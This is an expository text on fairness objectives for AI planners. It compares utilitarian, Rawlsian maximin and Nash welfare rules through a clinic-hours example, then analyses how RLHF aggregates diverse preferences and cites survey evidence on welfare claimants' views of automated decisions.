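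Another difficulty, raised by Amartya Sen, is that the theorem's utilities represent choices between lotteries and might not be proportional to well-being. Suppose the figures for the clinic measure well-being, and each person's utility is the square root of their figure. The sum of utilities is then about 285 for plan A, 292 for plan B and 245 for plan C, so the planner chooses plan B. Maximising this sum is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

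A person with such utilities would turn down a fair double-or-nothing bet on her own well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. The planner should maximise total well-being if it is right to be neutral about risks to one's own well-being, and give priority to the worse off if it is right to be cautious about them.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, argued that choices between lotteries reveal how much things matter to people. If someone pays $5 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1,000, he infers that they need $1,000 very badly and hardly care about losing $5. The philosopher John Rawls objected that such choices express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi's reading is plausible for someone who takes a financial risk to pay for university, but a person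 might also buy the ticket for the thrill. A planner that learns utilities from risky choices can't easily distinguish need from enjoyment of gambling.

### Rawls and the worst off

Harsanyi had a second argument for utilitarianism. He thought that to make a moral judgement about a society, we should imagine having an equal chance of being any of its members. In the clinic, that means a 90% chance of being a day worker and a 10% chance of being a night worker. The expected utility of each plan is then its average utility, which is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for plan A, 8.6 for plan B and 6 for plan C.

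John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971) uses a similar thought experiment but reaches a different conclusion. People in his "original position" choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it, their talents or their goals. Rawls argues that they should pick the option whose worst outcome is best. This rule, called maximin, would select plan C.

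Rawls accepts that maximin is a poor rule for most uncertain choices. He thinks it is reasonable when people have no basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they could guarantee themselves, and might otherwise end up with something they could hardly accept, such as serfdom. In his view, the original position meets all three conditions.

Harsanyi replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions. A New Yorker choosing between a dull local job and an excellent one in Chicago would have to take the local one, because the flight to Chicago might crash. He also argued that the rule does not avoid probabilities, because following it amounts to treating the worst case as almost certain. And if people in the original position had chosen this way, Harsanyi thought, everyone except the worst-off person could complain that the choice gave that person's interests too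 much weight.

Harsanyi's medical example is closer to what an AI planner might face. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one of them. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi says Rawls's principle would require giving it to the cancer patient, who is worse off, even though the otherwise healthy patient would gain far more from it.

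Rawls objected to such trade-offs because he held that passing over one person so that others can gain more treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi thought this stretched the phrase, since nobody uses the cancer patient's body or property. He added that if refusing someone a drug did count as treating him as a means, it would be even worse to refuse the healthy patient to give the cancer patient a smaller benefit.

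A better defence of Rawls is that his principle was never meant for cases like this. His difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. It covers income, wealth and positions of power, and applies to the basic institutions of a society that already guarantees equal liberties and fair opportunities. Rawls considers the objection that a billion dollars for the better off might depend on a penny for the worst off, and answers that such choices don't arise between real institutions. But they do arise for a planner that hands out drugs or appointments. Harsanyi's example may therefore not count against Rawls's theory, but it is a serious objection to an AI planner that uses max-min.

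Rawls later relied less on maximin. In 1974 he wrote that max-min as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things" (Rawls, *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* gives one reason for the change. People in the original position could instead choose to maximise average utility while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Nobody would then face an intolerable outcome, so one of Rawls's conditions for using maximin would no longer hold.

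Rawls answered this rival by appealing to reciprocity, since under the difference principle the better off never gain at the expense of the worse off. Otsuka (2025) notes in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls measured these gains from an equal division of income and wealth. Rawls also feared that a guaranteed minimum alone would leave a discouraged underclass with no stake in society. Whether it would depends on how people respond to inequality over many years, which matters more for an economy than for a clinic's opening hours.

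The two positions are closer in practice than the argument suggests. Harsanyi thought they would usually recommend similar policies, and Rawls granted that maximising average utility would come close to his own principle if people were cautious enough about risk. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, traces the remaining disagreement to different moral ideals, since Rawls models autonomy and reciprocity while Harsanyi models impersonality. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* calls the result a standoff, in which the case for maximin isn't compelling but the sum is only one of many functions we might be morally required to maximise.

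### What happens when one person's utilities are rescaled

Nash welfare is appealing partly because it needs no common unit of utility. As we saw earlier, doubling the night workers' figures makes their gain from plan B exceed the day workers' loss, so a utilitarian planner switches from A to B. An egalitarian planner switches from C to B, because plan B's minimum rises to 9, above plan C's 6. The Nash planner stays with plan B, because doubling ten people's utilities multiplies every plan's product by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

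This matters for AI planners, which often estimate utilities with a model. The scale of the estimates could vary between people for irrelevant reasons, for instance because the model has more data on some people and scores them more confidently. Sathvik, Bora and Tejaswini (2026) tested this in *FairFRESH* with an AI system that divides a household's food among its members. They built four-person households from US health-survey data and rescaled the estimated utilities of one random member in each.

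| Objective | Change to one member's utilities | Share of assignments that changed | Effect on that member's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Doubled | 35% | +16% |
| Egalitarian | Halved | 41% | +13% |
| Nash | Doubled | 0.2% | Almost none |
| Nash | Halved | 1.5% | Almost none |

The Nash assignments changed slightly because the system builds each division one item at a time, and rescaling can affect who picks first. When the researchers fixed the order of first picks, rescaling no longer changed the assignments. The results also suggest that someone could gain by exaggerating her utilities to a planner that maximises the sum, or by understating them to one that maximises the minimum.

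But a planner that ignores the unit in which each person's welfare is measured also ignores real differences in how much people gain. If the night workers were in severe pain and gained twice as much from every appointment, a planner maximising Nash welfare would still choose the same allocation.

Nash welfare also depends on where each person's scale starts. If we add 10 to each night worker's utility under every plan, the geometric mean is 10 for plan A and about 9.47 for plan B, so the Nash planner switches to plan A. The utilitarian planner doesn't change its choice, because every plan's sum rises by 100. In fair division, zero naturally means receiving nothing. For a public service the meaning is less obvious, and somebody has to decide whether zero is having no clinic, keeping the present hours or something else.

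### Why the product limits envy

Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues proved the result mentioned earlier, that maximising Nash welfare produces allocations that are both EF1 and Pareto-optimal when values are additive. In their 2019 paper, they called the rule's fairness "unreasonable" because the formula has no term for envy.

A division that maximises the product is Pareto-optimal when everyone has positive utility, since making someone better off and nobody worse off would raise the product. To show EF1, suppose i still envies j whichever single good we remove from j's share. We can then raise the product by moving one good from j to i, so the division did not maximise Nash welfare.

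1. Among the goods in j's share that i values, choose the good g that costs j least for each unit of value to i, so that vⱼ(g) / vᵢ(g) is as small as possible.
2. This ratio can't exceed the ratio for j's whole share. The fraction of j's utility that j loses with g is therefore at most vᵢ(g) / vᵢ(Aⱼ).
3. Since i envies j even without g, vᵢ(Aⱼ) is greater than vᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(g). So j loses a smaller fraction than vᵢ(g) / (vᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(g)).
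4. That last fraction is exactly the loss to j that would cancel i's gain in the product. Since j loses less, the product rises.

For example, if one person has five identical goods and another has one, the product is 5. Moving one good to the second person raises the product to 4 × 2 = 8, and moving another raises it to 3 × 3 = 9.

*A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* (Suksompong, 2022) shows that, among objectives that add up some function of each person's utility, only Nash welfare guarantees EF1. Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, belongs to this group because maximising it is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. Yuen and Suksompong then extended the result to objectives that combine utilities in any other way.

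*Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, October 2026) shows that Nash welfare is still the only objective that works when the guarantee is weakened to envy-freeness up to k goods, for any fixed number k. This guarantee means that any envy can be removed by taking away at most k goods. The same is true of proportionality up to k goods. The result covers all objectives that are continuous and strictly increasing when everyone has positive utility, and it holds even if all the goods are identical.

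An example with identical goods shows why maximising the sum or the minimum fails. Suppose Ana and Ben divide 100 hours of a tutor's time, and Ana values each hour at 1 while Ben values each at 3. The sum is highest when Ben gets all 100 hours. Maximising the minimum gives Ana 75 hours and Ben 25, so that both have a utility of 75, but Ben envies Ana until we remove 50 of her hours. The product is highest when each gets 50. As the total number of hours grows, the number we must remove to end the envy under the sum or the minimum exceeds any fixed k.

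The proof by Celine and colleagues generalises this. When goods are identical and plentiful, proportionality up to k goods requires an almost equal split, whatever scale each person uses, and only maximising the product always leads to that split. The exception is when all utilities are whole numbers, because maximum harmonic welfare then guarantees EF1 too. This rule replaces each person's utility with a harmonic sum (3 becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3) and maximises the total of those sums. It can give a higher total utility than Nash welfare.

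EF1 still permits some envy, even when the planner could avoid it. In the earlier example of the laptop, bicycle and phone, maximising Nash welfare gives Ana 9 and Ben 4 (a product of 36), although an envy-free division would give them 6 and 5 (a product of 30). Max-min would choose the envy-free division here. A planner that cares most about avoiding envy should therefore look for an envy-free division first and maximise Nash welfare if none exists.

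The guarantee can also weaken when the planner faces further constraints. For instance, *Fairness under Equal-Sized Bundles* (2025) proves only an approximate version of it when everyone must receive the same number of goods. Maximising the product exactly is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large problems. Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish (2017), in *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations*, avoid this problem with an algorithm that finds an EF1 and Pareto-optimal division without maximising the product. It is fast as long as the numbers in people's valuations aren't too large.

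### Is a coin toss fairer than simply choosing someone?

Suppose Ana and Ben have equal claims to one laptop, and each would get a utility of 1 from having it and 0 from not having it. The sum of expected utilities is 1 + 0 = 1 if the planner gives the laptop to Ana, and ½ + ½ = 1 if the planner tosses a coin. A utilitarian planner is therefore indifferent. Peter Diamond (1967) objected in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* that the coin toss is better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

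He objected to Harsanyi's premise that the planner ranks lotteries by the expected value of a score. Giving the laptop to Ana has the same score as giving it to Ben, so any lottery between the two must have that score too.

A utilitarian could reply that an indifferent planner is free to toss the coin, and that doing so has practical benefits, such as preventing favouritism and making the result easier to accept. But if Ana's utility from the laptop were slightly higher, at 1.01, then unless those benefits outweighed the difference, a planner maximising the sum would always give it to her and Ben would have no chance.

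Another reply is to count unfairness as part of the outcome. Going without the laptop after losing a fair toss may be better for Ben than going without because the planner never considered him. If so, his utilities differ in the two cases, and the sum favours the coin. The reply is reasonable if people care about how they were treated. However, it makes the theorem harder to apply, because the proof requires that every outcome can be combined freely with every other, and an outcome such as "lost a fair toss" can't be. It also lets a defender of the sum explain away almost any counterexample by describing the outcomes differently.

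A planner could instead use an objective that favours equality, but it then has to decide whether to equalise people's chances or their outcomes. The joint lottery from Harsanyi's proof helps distinguish the two.

| Allocation | Sum of expected utilities | Product of expected utilities | Expected product of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets the laptop | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin decides which of them gets the laptop | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
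| A coin decides whether both get a laptop or neither does | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A planner that maximises the product of expected utilities prefers either coin toss to simply choosing Ana, because it values equal chances. If it maximises the expected product instead, it values equal outcomes. The coin toss between Ana and Ben then scores no better than choosing Ana, because one of them always ends up with nothing.

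Both alternatives to the sum have a drawback. Suppose a planner maximises the product of expected utilities and tosses a coin to decide whether Ana or Ben gets the laptop. If Ana wins, handing her the laptop gives a product of 0, while a second toss gives 1/4, so the planner would keep tossing and never hand it over. To avoid this, it has to remember that Ben already had his chance.

A planner that maximises the expected product can choose an option that everyone likes less than another. Suppose the joint lottery gave Ana and Ben only a 40% chance of a laptop each. Both would prefer the coin flip that decides between them, which gives each a 50% chance. But the expected product is 0.4 for the joint lottery and 0 for the coin flip, so the planner would choose the joint lottery.

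## Does planning for the average neglect minorities?

A planner that aims at the average may serve people with unusual needs badly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of the people who judge a model's answers like them direct and 40% like careful caveats. A model trained on their averaged preferences learns to be direct, so it suits the 40% badly every time they use it. The harm adds up for someone in the minority on formality, level of detail and style, because the model is wrong for her in all three ways. Training may also fail to pick up her views, because models tend to mispredict minority preferences even when they predict the majority's well.

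The complaint that averaging neglects minorities is common in research on RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for failing to take minority preferences into account when ethics requires it. According to *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, majority groups dominate the reward that a model learns.

An AI planner with this fault would harm people more than an annoying tone does. The clinic's night workers could lose out on opening hours, then staffing, then the next budget, because the day workers would outnumber them every time.

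### The average, the majority and the fitted person

Maximising average utility and majority voting can lead to opposite choices, though people who raise this objection often treat them as the same. Suppose 60% of people like direct answers and gain 1 each from getting them, while 40% like answers with caveats and gain 2 each from those. Direct answers then add 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 to average utility, and answers with caveats add 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. A majority vote picks direct answers, but average utility is higher with caveats. This is true whenever each person in the minority gains more than 1.5 times as much as each person in the majority.

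The same thing happens in the clinic if night workers get 20 from plan B instead of 5, perhaps because some of them need a treatment that only works at night.

| Plan | Utility of each day worker (90 people) | Utility of each night worker (10 people) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (day hours only) | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B (some night hours) | 9 | 20 | 10.1 |
| C (an even split) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

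Plan A still beats either alternative by 90 votes to 10. But plan B now has the highest average utility, so a planner maximising the average would choose B, overruling 90% of patients to benefit the other 10%. The utilitarian objective may have other faults, but it does not always give the majority what they prefer.

RLHF does not aim directly at either of these targets. It fits one reward to everybody's comparisons, as if they all came from a single person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this person a "mythical" user in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Whether this user would choose plan A or plan B depends on how people make comparisons.

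### How RLHF fits one reward to many people

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. People see pairs of outputs and say which of the two they prefer.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each output a score that explains these choices as well as possible.
3. The developer trains the language model to produce outputs with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

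The second step generally uses the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability:

P(x beats y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two outputs with equal rewards each win half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, the output with the higher reward wins 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, it wins 95% of the time. The developer picks the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. This method treats all disagreement as noise around one shared scale, even when people want different things.

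To see what happens when they do, suppose that each patient compares plans according to a Bradley-Terry model with her own utilities:

P(a person prefers x to y) = σ(β × (u(x) − u(y)))

The number β measures how reliably people choose the option they value more. People with a large β nearly always do (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Gölz and colleagues call β the temperature, but Halpern and colleagues' term, "inverse temperature", is more accurate because a higher β makes choices less random.

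Gölz and colleagues assume utilities between 0 and 1, so we divide the clinic's figures by 20. Plan A is then worth 0.5 to a day worker and 0 to a night worker, and plan B is worth 0.45 and 1. If everyone is equally likely to take part in a comparison, plan A does as follows against plan B:

| β | Day workers prefer A | Night workers prefer A | Share of all comparisons that A wins | Plan with the higher reward |
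|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | σ(0.5) = 62.2% | σ(−10) = 0.005% | 0.9 × 62.2% + 0.1 × 0.005% = 56.0% | A |
| 1 | σ(0.05) = 51.2% | σ(−1) = 26.9% | 0.9 × 51.2% + 0.1 × 26.9% = 48.8% | B |

Everyone's utilities are the same in both rows. The planner picks the plan that is better for the average patient when people choose loosely, and the worse plan when they choose sharply. It switches at a β of about 4.35.

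This is surprising because the planner learns more from careful choices about which plan each person prefers. But the planner learns less about how strongly each person prefers it, because nobody can choose an option more than 100% of the time. With β = 10, a night worker who gets 5 from plan B already chooses it over plan A 92% of the time, and one who gets 20 chooses it almost always. Raising what night workers get from plan B from 5 to 20 therefore lowers plan A's share of all comparisons only from 56.8% to 56.0%, even though plan B then has the higher average. With β = 1, the same change lowers plan A's share from 50.5% to 48.8%, and the planner switches to plan B. When β is small, σ is almost a straight line over the relevant range, so adding up people's choices comes close to adding up their utilities.

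With β = 10, the fitted person doesn't resemble anyone at the clinic. She prefers plan A 56% of the time, while real day workers prefer it 62% of the time and real night workers almost never do. If we convert her reward back to the clinic's scale, plan A is worth about 0.5 more to her than plan B, whereas it is worth 1.1 less than plan B to the average patient.

Training can then make a model strongly favor a plan whose reward is only slightly higher. Plan A's reward exceeds plan B's by 0.24. If a model originally recommended the two plans equally often, and training multiplies the odds of recommending plan A by e raised to ten times that gap, the model will recommend plan A 92% of the time.

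### RLHF is not quite majority rule

When a developer compares more than two outputs, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks them by how often each one beats another output drawn at random, if every output can have its own score. Social choice theorists call this the Borda rule. Halpern and colleagues point out that it tends to favour outputs that most people find acceptable over polarising ones. This can benefit a minority, because a compromise may rank above the majority's favourite.

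The result also depends on which plans the developer includes in the comparisons. With β = 10, plan A beats plan C in 80% of comparisons and plan B beats it in 84%. If people compare all three plans equally often, plan A's win over plan B outweighs plan B's larger margin over plan C, and plan A gets the highest reward. If the planner had drafted four nearly identical versions of plan C, plan A would win 75.0% of its comparisons and plan B 75.7%, so plan B would get the highest reward even though nobody's wishes had changed. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a real risk for language models, which often produce many paraphrases of one answer.

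Some developers collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. In the clinic, a large enough panel would turn plan A's 56% into a win for plan A, and the reward model's training data would leave out the other 44%. This is much closer to the majority rule that critics have in mind. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research showing that majority votes on labels can under-represent some social groups.

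A fitted reward can even contradict a preference that everyone shares. Real reward models have to score outputs they have never seen, so they calculate rewards from an output's features and can't set each score independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model may give the lower score to an output that every person prefers, because the best overall fit can get one unanimous comparison wrong in order to match many others.

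### MaxMin-RLHF and the early evidence

An influential early version of the minority objection came from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They observed that a single reward, fitted to pooled data, tries to reproduce the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. They then compared the resulting model with one tailored to a particular group, and proved that the group's loss has a minimum size:

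loss ≥ K × ε × (1 − η)

Here η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how far its preferences differ from other people's, and K combines several constants of the model and its training. With only two groups, ε is the same for both. The minimum loss is then nine times as large for a 10% minority as for a 90% majority, because 1 − η is 0.9 for the minority and 0.1 for the majority.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but that name may overstate the finding. If groups want different things, any single model, even one trained to help the worst-off group, will serve some group less well than a model tailored to it. The useful part of the theorem is the factor 1 − η, which shows that the guaranteed loss is larger for smaller groups.

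Their alternative applies the egalitarian objective to groups:

1. Start with several reward models, and assign each person to the one that best predicts her choices.
2. Refit each reward model to the people assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the groups settle.
3. Find the group that the language model currently serves worst, according to that group's reward.
4. Train the language model a little further on that group's reward, then return to step 3.

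In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated feedback favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, while GPT-4 simulated people with different tastes. The table gives the results for one pair of groups. Accuracy is how often the reward model predicted a group's choices correctly, and the win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by that group's tastes, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

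| Training | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Win rate for majority | Win rate for minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward, groups 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

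Chakraborty and colleagues tested three pairs of groups, and the smaller group had the lower win rate in all nine runs with groups of unequal size. Once one group was twice the size of the other, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance. Training on that reward then produced answers the minority liked less than the original model's.

The gains from the max-min method are less certain. Each win rate comes from only 50 test prompts, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance. The method also seems to have learned its two rewards from groups of equal size, which makes the 1:1 row the fairest comparison. Compared with that row, the second group's win rate rose from 52% to 60%, and the first group's hardly changed.

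These experiments are good evidence that a fitted person can misrepresent a minority. They provide little evidence about average utility, because nobody measured how much either group cared about its preferences. If the majority cared a great deal and the minority only slightly, the model that neglected the minority could still have produced the highest average utility.

### How much average utility can be lost?

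Gölz and colleagues took up the missing question. They define the distortion of a training method as:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility that the method delivers

Distortion is the worst-case ratio over all possible populations, with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 would mean the method always finds the best result for the average person. In the changed clinic with β = 10, RLHF picks plan A, and the ratio is 10.1 / 9 = 1.12. The ratio can be much higher for other populations.

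They compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use a reward. Two versions of a model compete, and a version scores whenever people prefer its output. The method looks for a version that wins at least half the time against any rival. If no single output beats all the others, the model mixes several. The method is unrelated to Nash welfare, though both are named after the same mathematician. It doesn't help the night workers here either, because plan A beats both other plans when β = 10.

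If training can change the model as much as it likes, the guarantees depend only on β:

| β | How often a person prefers an output worth 1 to one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit on distortion of RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The figures for Nash learning come from this formula:

D = (β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

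For large β, D is close to β/2. RLHF's distortion is at most D², and Gölz and colleagues prove that it is at least about β when β is large, roughly twice that of Nash learning. They consider 4.6 a plausible value for β, since people might pick the worst option over the best about 1% of the time. At that value, Nash learning achieves at least 43% of the best achievable average, and RLHF at least 18%. These are worst cases, and a typical population should do better.

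The proof for Nash learning is short. For utilities between 0 and 1, the curve σ lies below a straight-line bound, which gives:

P(x beats y) − ½ ≤ β × (¼ × average utility of x − ℓ × average utility of y)

Here ℓ = (σ(β) − ½) / β, which is always below ¼. Let x be the output of Nash learning and y the output with the highest average utility. Since x beats any rival at least half the time, the left side is at least 0. The right side must then also be at least 0, so the average utility of y is at most D = 1/(4ℓ) times that of x. If σ were a straight line, ℓ would be ¼ and x would have the same average utility as y.

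No method can avoid some loss with this kind of data. Suppose β is 4.6, and 10.5% of people value one special output at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special output at 0 and all others at 0.05. The minority nearly always chooses the special output and the majority leans slightly against it. These effects cancel, so every pair of outputs splits people 50–50. The special output has an average utility of about 0.105, which is 2.3 times the 0.045 average for each of the others. But if each person makes only one comparison, the data would look the same whichever output was special, so a planner with many outputs to choose from could do no better than guess.

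If people made several comparisons each, a planner might notice that a few of them always chose the same output. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify what kinds of people there are, under fairly mild assumptions. But RLHF and Nash learning don't use this information, and Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit applies to both.

### Does RLHF fail badly in practice?

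RLHF looks much worse when training must keep a model close to its original behaviour, as it usually must. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps the same guarantee.

A numerical version of Gölz and colleagues' example shows how. Suppose β = 10 and there are three outputs. One person in 2,000 values output b at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. The original model hardly ever produces c, and training isn't allowed to change that, so the choice is between a and b. But c appears in the comparisons 5,000 times as often as a or b, so the rewards of a and b depend almost entirely on how often they beat c. Both nearly always lose, but b wins about 5.5 times in 10,000 and a only 3.7 times, because the few people who value b almost always choose it over c. RLHF therefore chooses b, whose average utility is 0.0005, over a,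 whose average utility is 0.1.

This terrible result harms a large majority, 1,999 of every 2,000 people. High distortion means that people lose on average, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the losses fall on majorities or minorities. The exponential bound therefore doesn't prove that RLHF neglects minorities.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the outputs that people compare and the outputs that the model originally produces. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both this paper and the earlier one, so this one is best read as a refinement. For a version of RLHF that caps the fitted rewards, the distortion in a representative case is of the order of β × B, apart from logarithmic factors. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an output's frequency in the comparisons and its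 frequency in the original model. A thousandfold mismatch gives a B of about 7, and a millionfold mismatch only doubles that. Without any mismatch, RLHF's distortion is of the order of β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

The paper's subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", which seems fair if developers collect comparisons of their own model's outputs. Chakraborty and colleagues describe this as the standard pipeline. The mismatch could be larger when a developer reuses comparisons of another model's outputs. How developers choose the pairs also matters. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion has no limit if certain outputs tend to appear together. They worry about this for Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that fits the same kind of reward to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

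In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that pooled training has the same effect on everyone's expected welfare as answering each question by picking a random person from the training data and following that person's choice. The proof assumes that the training questions resemble the questions the AI is asked in use, and that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an output's features.

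If the clinic could redraw its hours every week, this procedure would select plan A in 56% of weeks and plan B in 44% when β = 10. Average utility would be about 9.5, between plan A's 9 and plan B's 10.1. If people always chose the plan they preferred, plan B would be selected in one week in ten, in proportion to the night workers' numbers, and the average would fall to 9.1. The minority would still get its way in some weeks, which would never happen under majority rule. The planner in the earlier calculation always picked plan A because it maximised the fitted reward, whereas here the model's answers vary as much as people's do. How far training pushes a model towards the highest reward therefore strongly affects how often minorities get their way.

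Choosing a person at random still ignores how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that it can deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the best achievable welfare. The worst case is when a small group with a very strong preference opposes a large majority with a weak one, and the changed clinic is a mild example. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language models' answers, and generally didn't find it. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on what mattered and differed in how strongly they felt. In the trolley problems and the language-model answers, people's preferences went in opposite directions.

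These four datasets are reassuring about the average, but they don't cover many of the services that AI planners allocate. A general survey could easily miss a group like the night workers, who have a strong need that hardly anyone else shares.

### When the planner measures the average perfectly

Better data and training can, at least in principle, solve the problems described so far, but they can't help the night workers in the original clinic example, where plan B gives them 5 each. Plan A has the highest average in that case, so a planner that knows every utility exactly will still choose it and leave the ten night workers with nothing.

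Something similar happens with real preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated what 2,387 people wanted from a language model's answers, then calculated the model that would maximise their total welfare. Some of them would have been better off with a model that picked between answers at random. Gölz and colleagues, whose work is about average utility, also call a high average "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a varied population.

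A utilitarian can reply that the planner in the clinic case did not neglect the night workers, since each of them counted exactly as much as each day worker. Under plan B, the day workers would lose 90 in total and the night workers would gain 50. If plan B had been worth more than 9 to each night worker, the planner would have chosen it. Choosing it anyway would treat a day worker's loss as less important than an equal loss to a night worker, and the day workers could fairly ask for a justification.

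The utilitarian may also suspect that we are intuitively adjusting the utilities for harms they should already include. When we hear that ten people get nothing from a clinic, we imagine untreated illness and lost wages. If the utilities leave out those harms, the planner should correct the utilities and keep the objective.

Both replies have merit, but the first depends on adding up losses across people. No day worker loses more than 1 under plan B, while each night worker loses 5 under plan A. Someone who thinks a planner should justify a plan to each person separately will find each night worker's complaint much stronger than any day worker's. The utilitarian's best response is to increase the number of day workers. If 9,000 day workers each lost 1 under plan B so that the same ten night workers could gain 5 each, most of us would start to doubt plan B, but a rule based only on the largest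 individual loss would still favor it.

Another argument for planning for the average is that people win some decisions and lose others. Suppose the clinic's planner makes many choices like this one, and a different random tenth of the patients is in the minority each time. In the long run, everyone averages about 9 per decision if the planner always picks the plan with the highest average, but only 8.6 if it always picks the equivalent of plan B, so even the people who lost today would have reason to support planning for the average.

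This defence fails when the same people lose every time. Night workers who are outvoted on opening hours probably also need different transport, childcare and pharmacies, and a planner that used the average to decide all of these could leave them with nothing each time. Their long-run average would then be 0, while the day workers' would be 10.

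## Do the people most affected by an allocation want what the average person wants?

The clinic example assumes that night workers differ from the other patients. Real groups may differ less, or in ways outsiders wouldn't guess. Dong and colleagues looked for such differences in views on welfare benefits. In three studies, they asked 3,249 people in the US and UK to weigh faster AI decisions against more wrongful rejections, and compared the answers of people who claim benefits with those of people who don't.

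### Faster decisions or fewer wrongful rejections

The first study, in February 2022, used a US sample representative by age, sex and ethnicity. People compared a public servant who takes eight weeks to decide a claim with a faster AI program that wrongly rejects more claims. They rated 36 combinations of speed and error on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). About half answered from their own group's perspective, so claimants imagined applying themselves and non-claimants imagined someone else in their city applying. The rest took the other group's perspective.

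The second study, in September 2022, was about Universal Credit, a British benefit, and included almost as many claimants as non-claimants. Participants also earned £0.03 for each prediction that came within 5 points of the other group's average.

| | US study | UK study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 (20% claimants) | 1,462 (48% claimants) |
| Time saved by the AI | 1–6 weeks out of 8 | 0–3 weeks out of 4 |
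| Additional wrongful rejections | 5–30% | 0–20% |
| Average accuracy loss accepted per week saved | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Gap in willingness to use AI (claimants lower) | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Claimants' predictions of non-claimants | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (may be chance) |
| Non-claimants' predictions of claimants | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |

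An agency that applied these averages to 10,000 eligible applicants would accept 240 more wrongful rejections in the US, or 500 in the UK, to shorten everyone's wait by a week.

Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to use AI in all 56 combinations, but the average gap is small compared with the differences within each group. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, UK participants' average willingness to use it was 45.4, with a standard deviation of 28.7. The gap of 5.7 is about a fifth of that standard deviation. If both groups' answers followed a bell curve with this spread, a randomly chosen claimant would be less willing than a randomly chosen non-claimant only about 56% of the time.

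The gap was larger for some combinations. It reached 12.8 points in the US when the AI was only slightly faster and made only slightly more errors. A cautious agency might well consider that kind of system first.

A survey of the whole public would mostly hide the gap. Claimants make up a fifth of the US sample, so the overall average is about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points above the claimants'. An agency that calibrated its system to this average would closely follow the non-claimants' preferences, although it is the claimants who wait for the money and suffer from the errors.

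### Can outsiders guess what claimants want?

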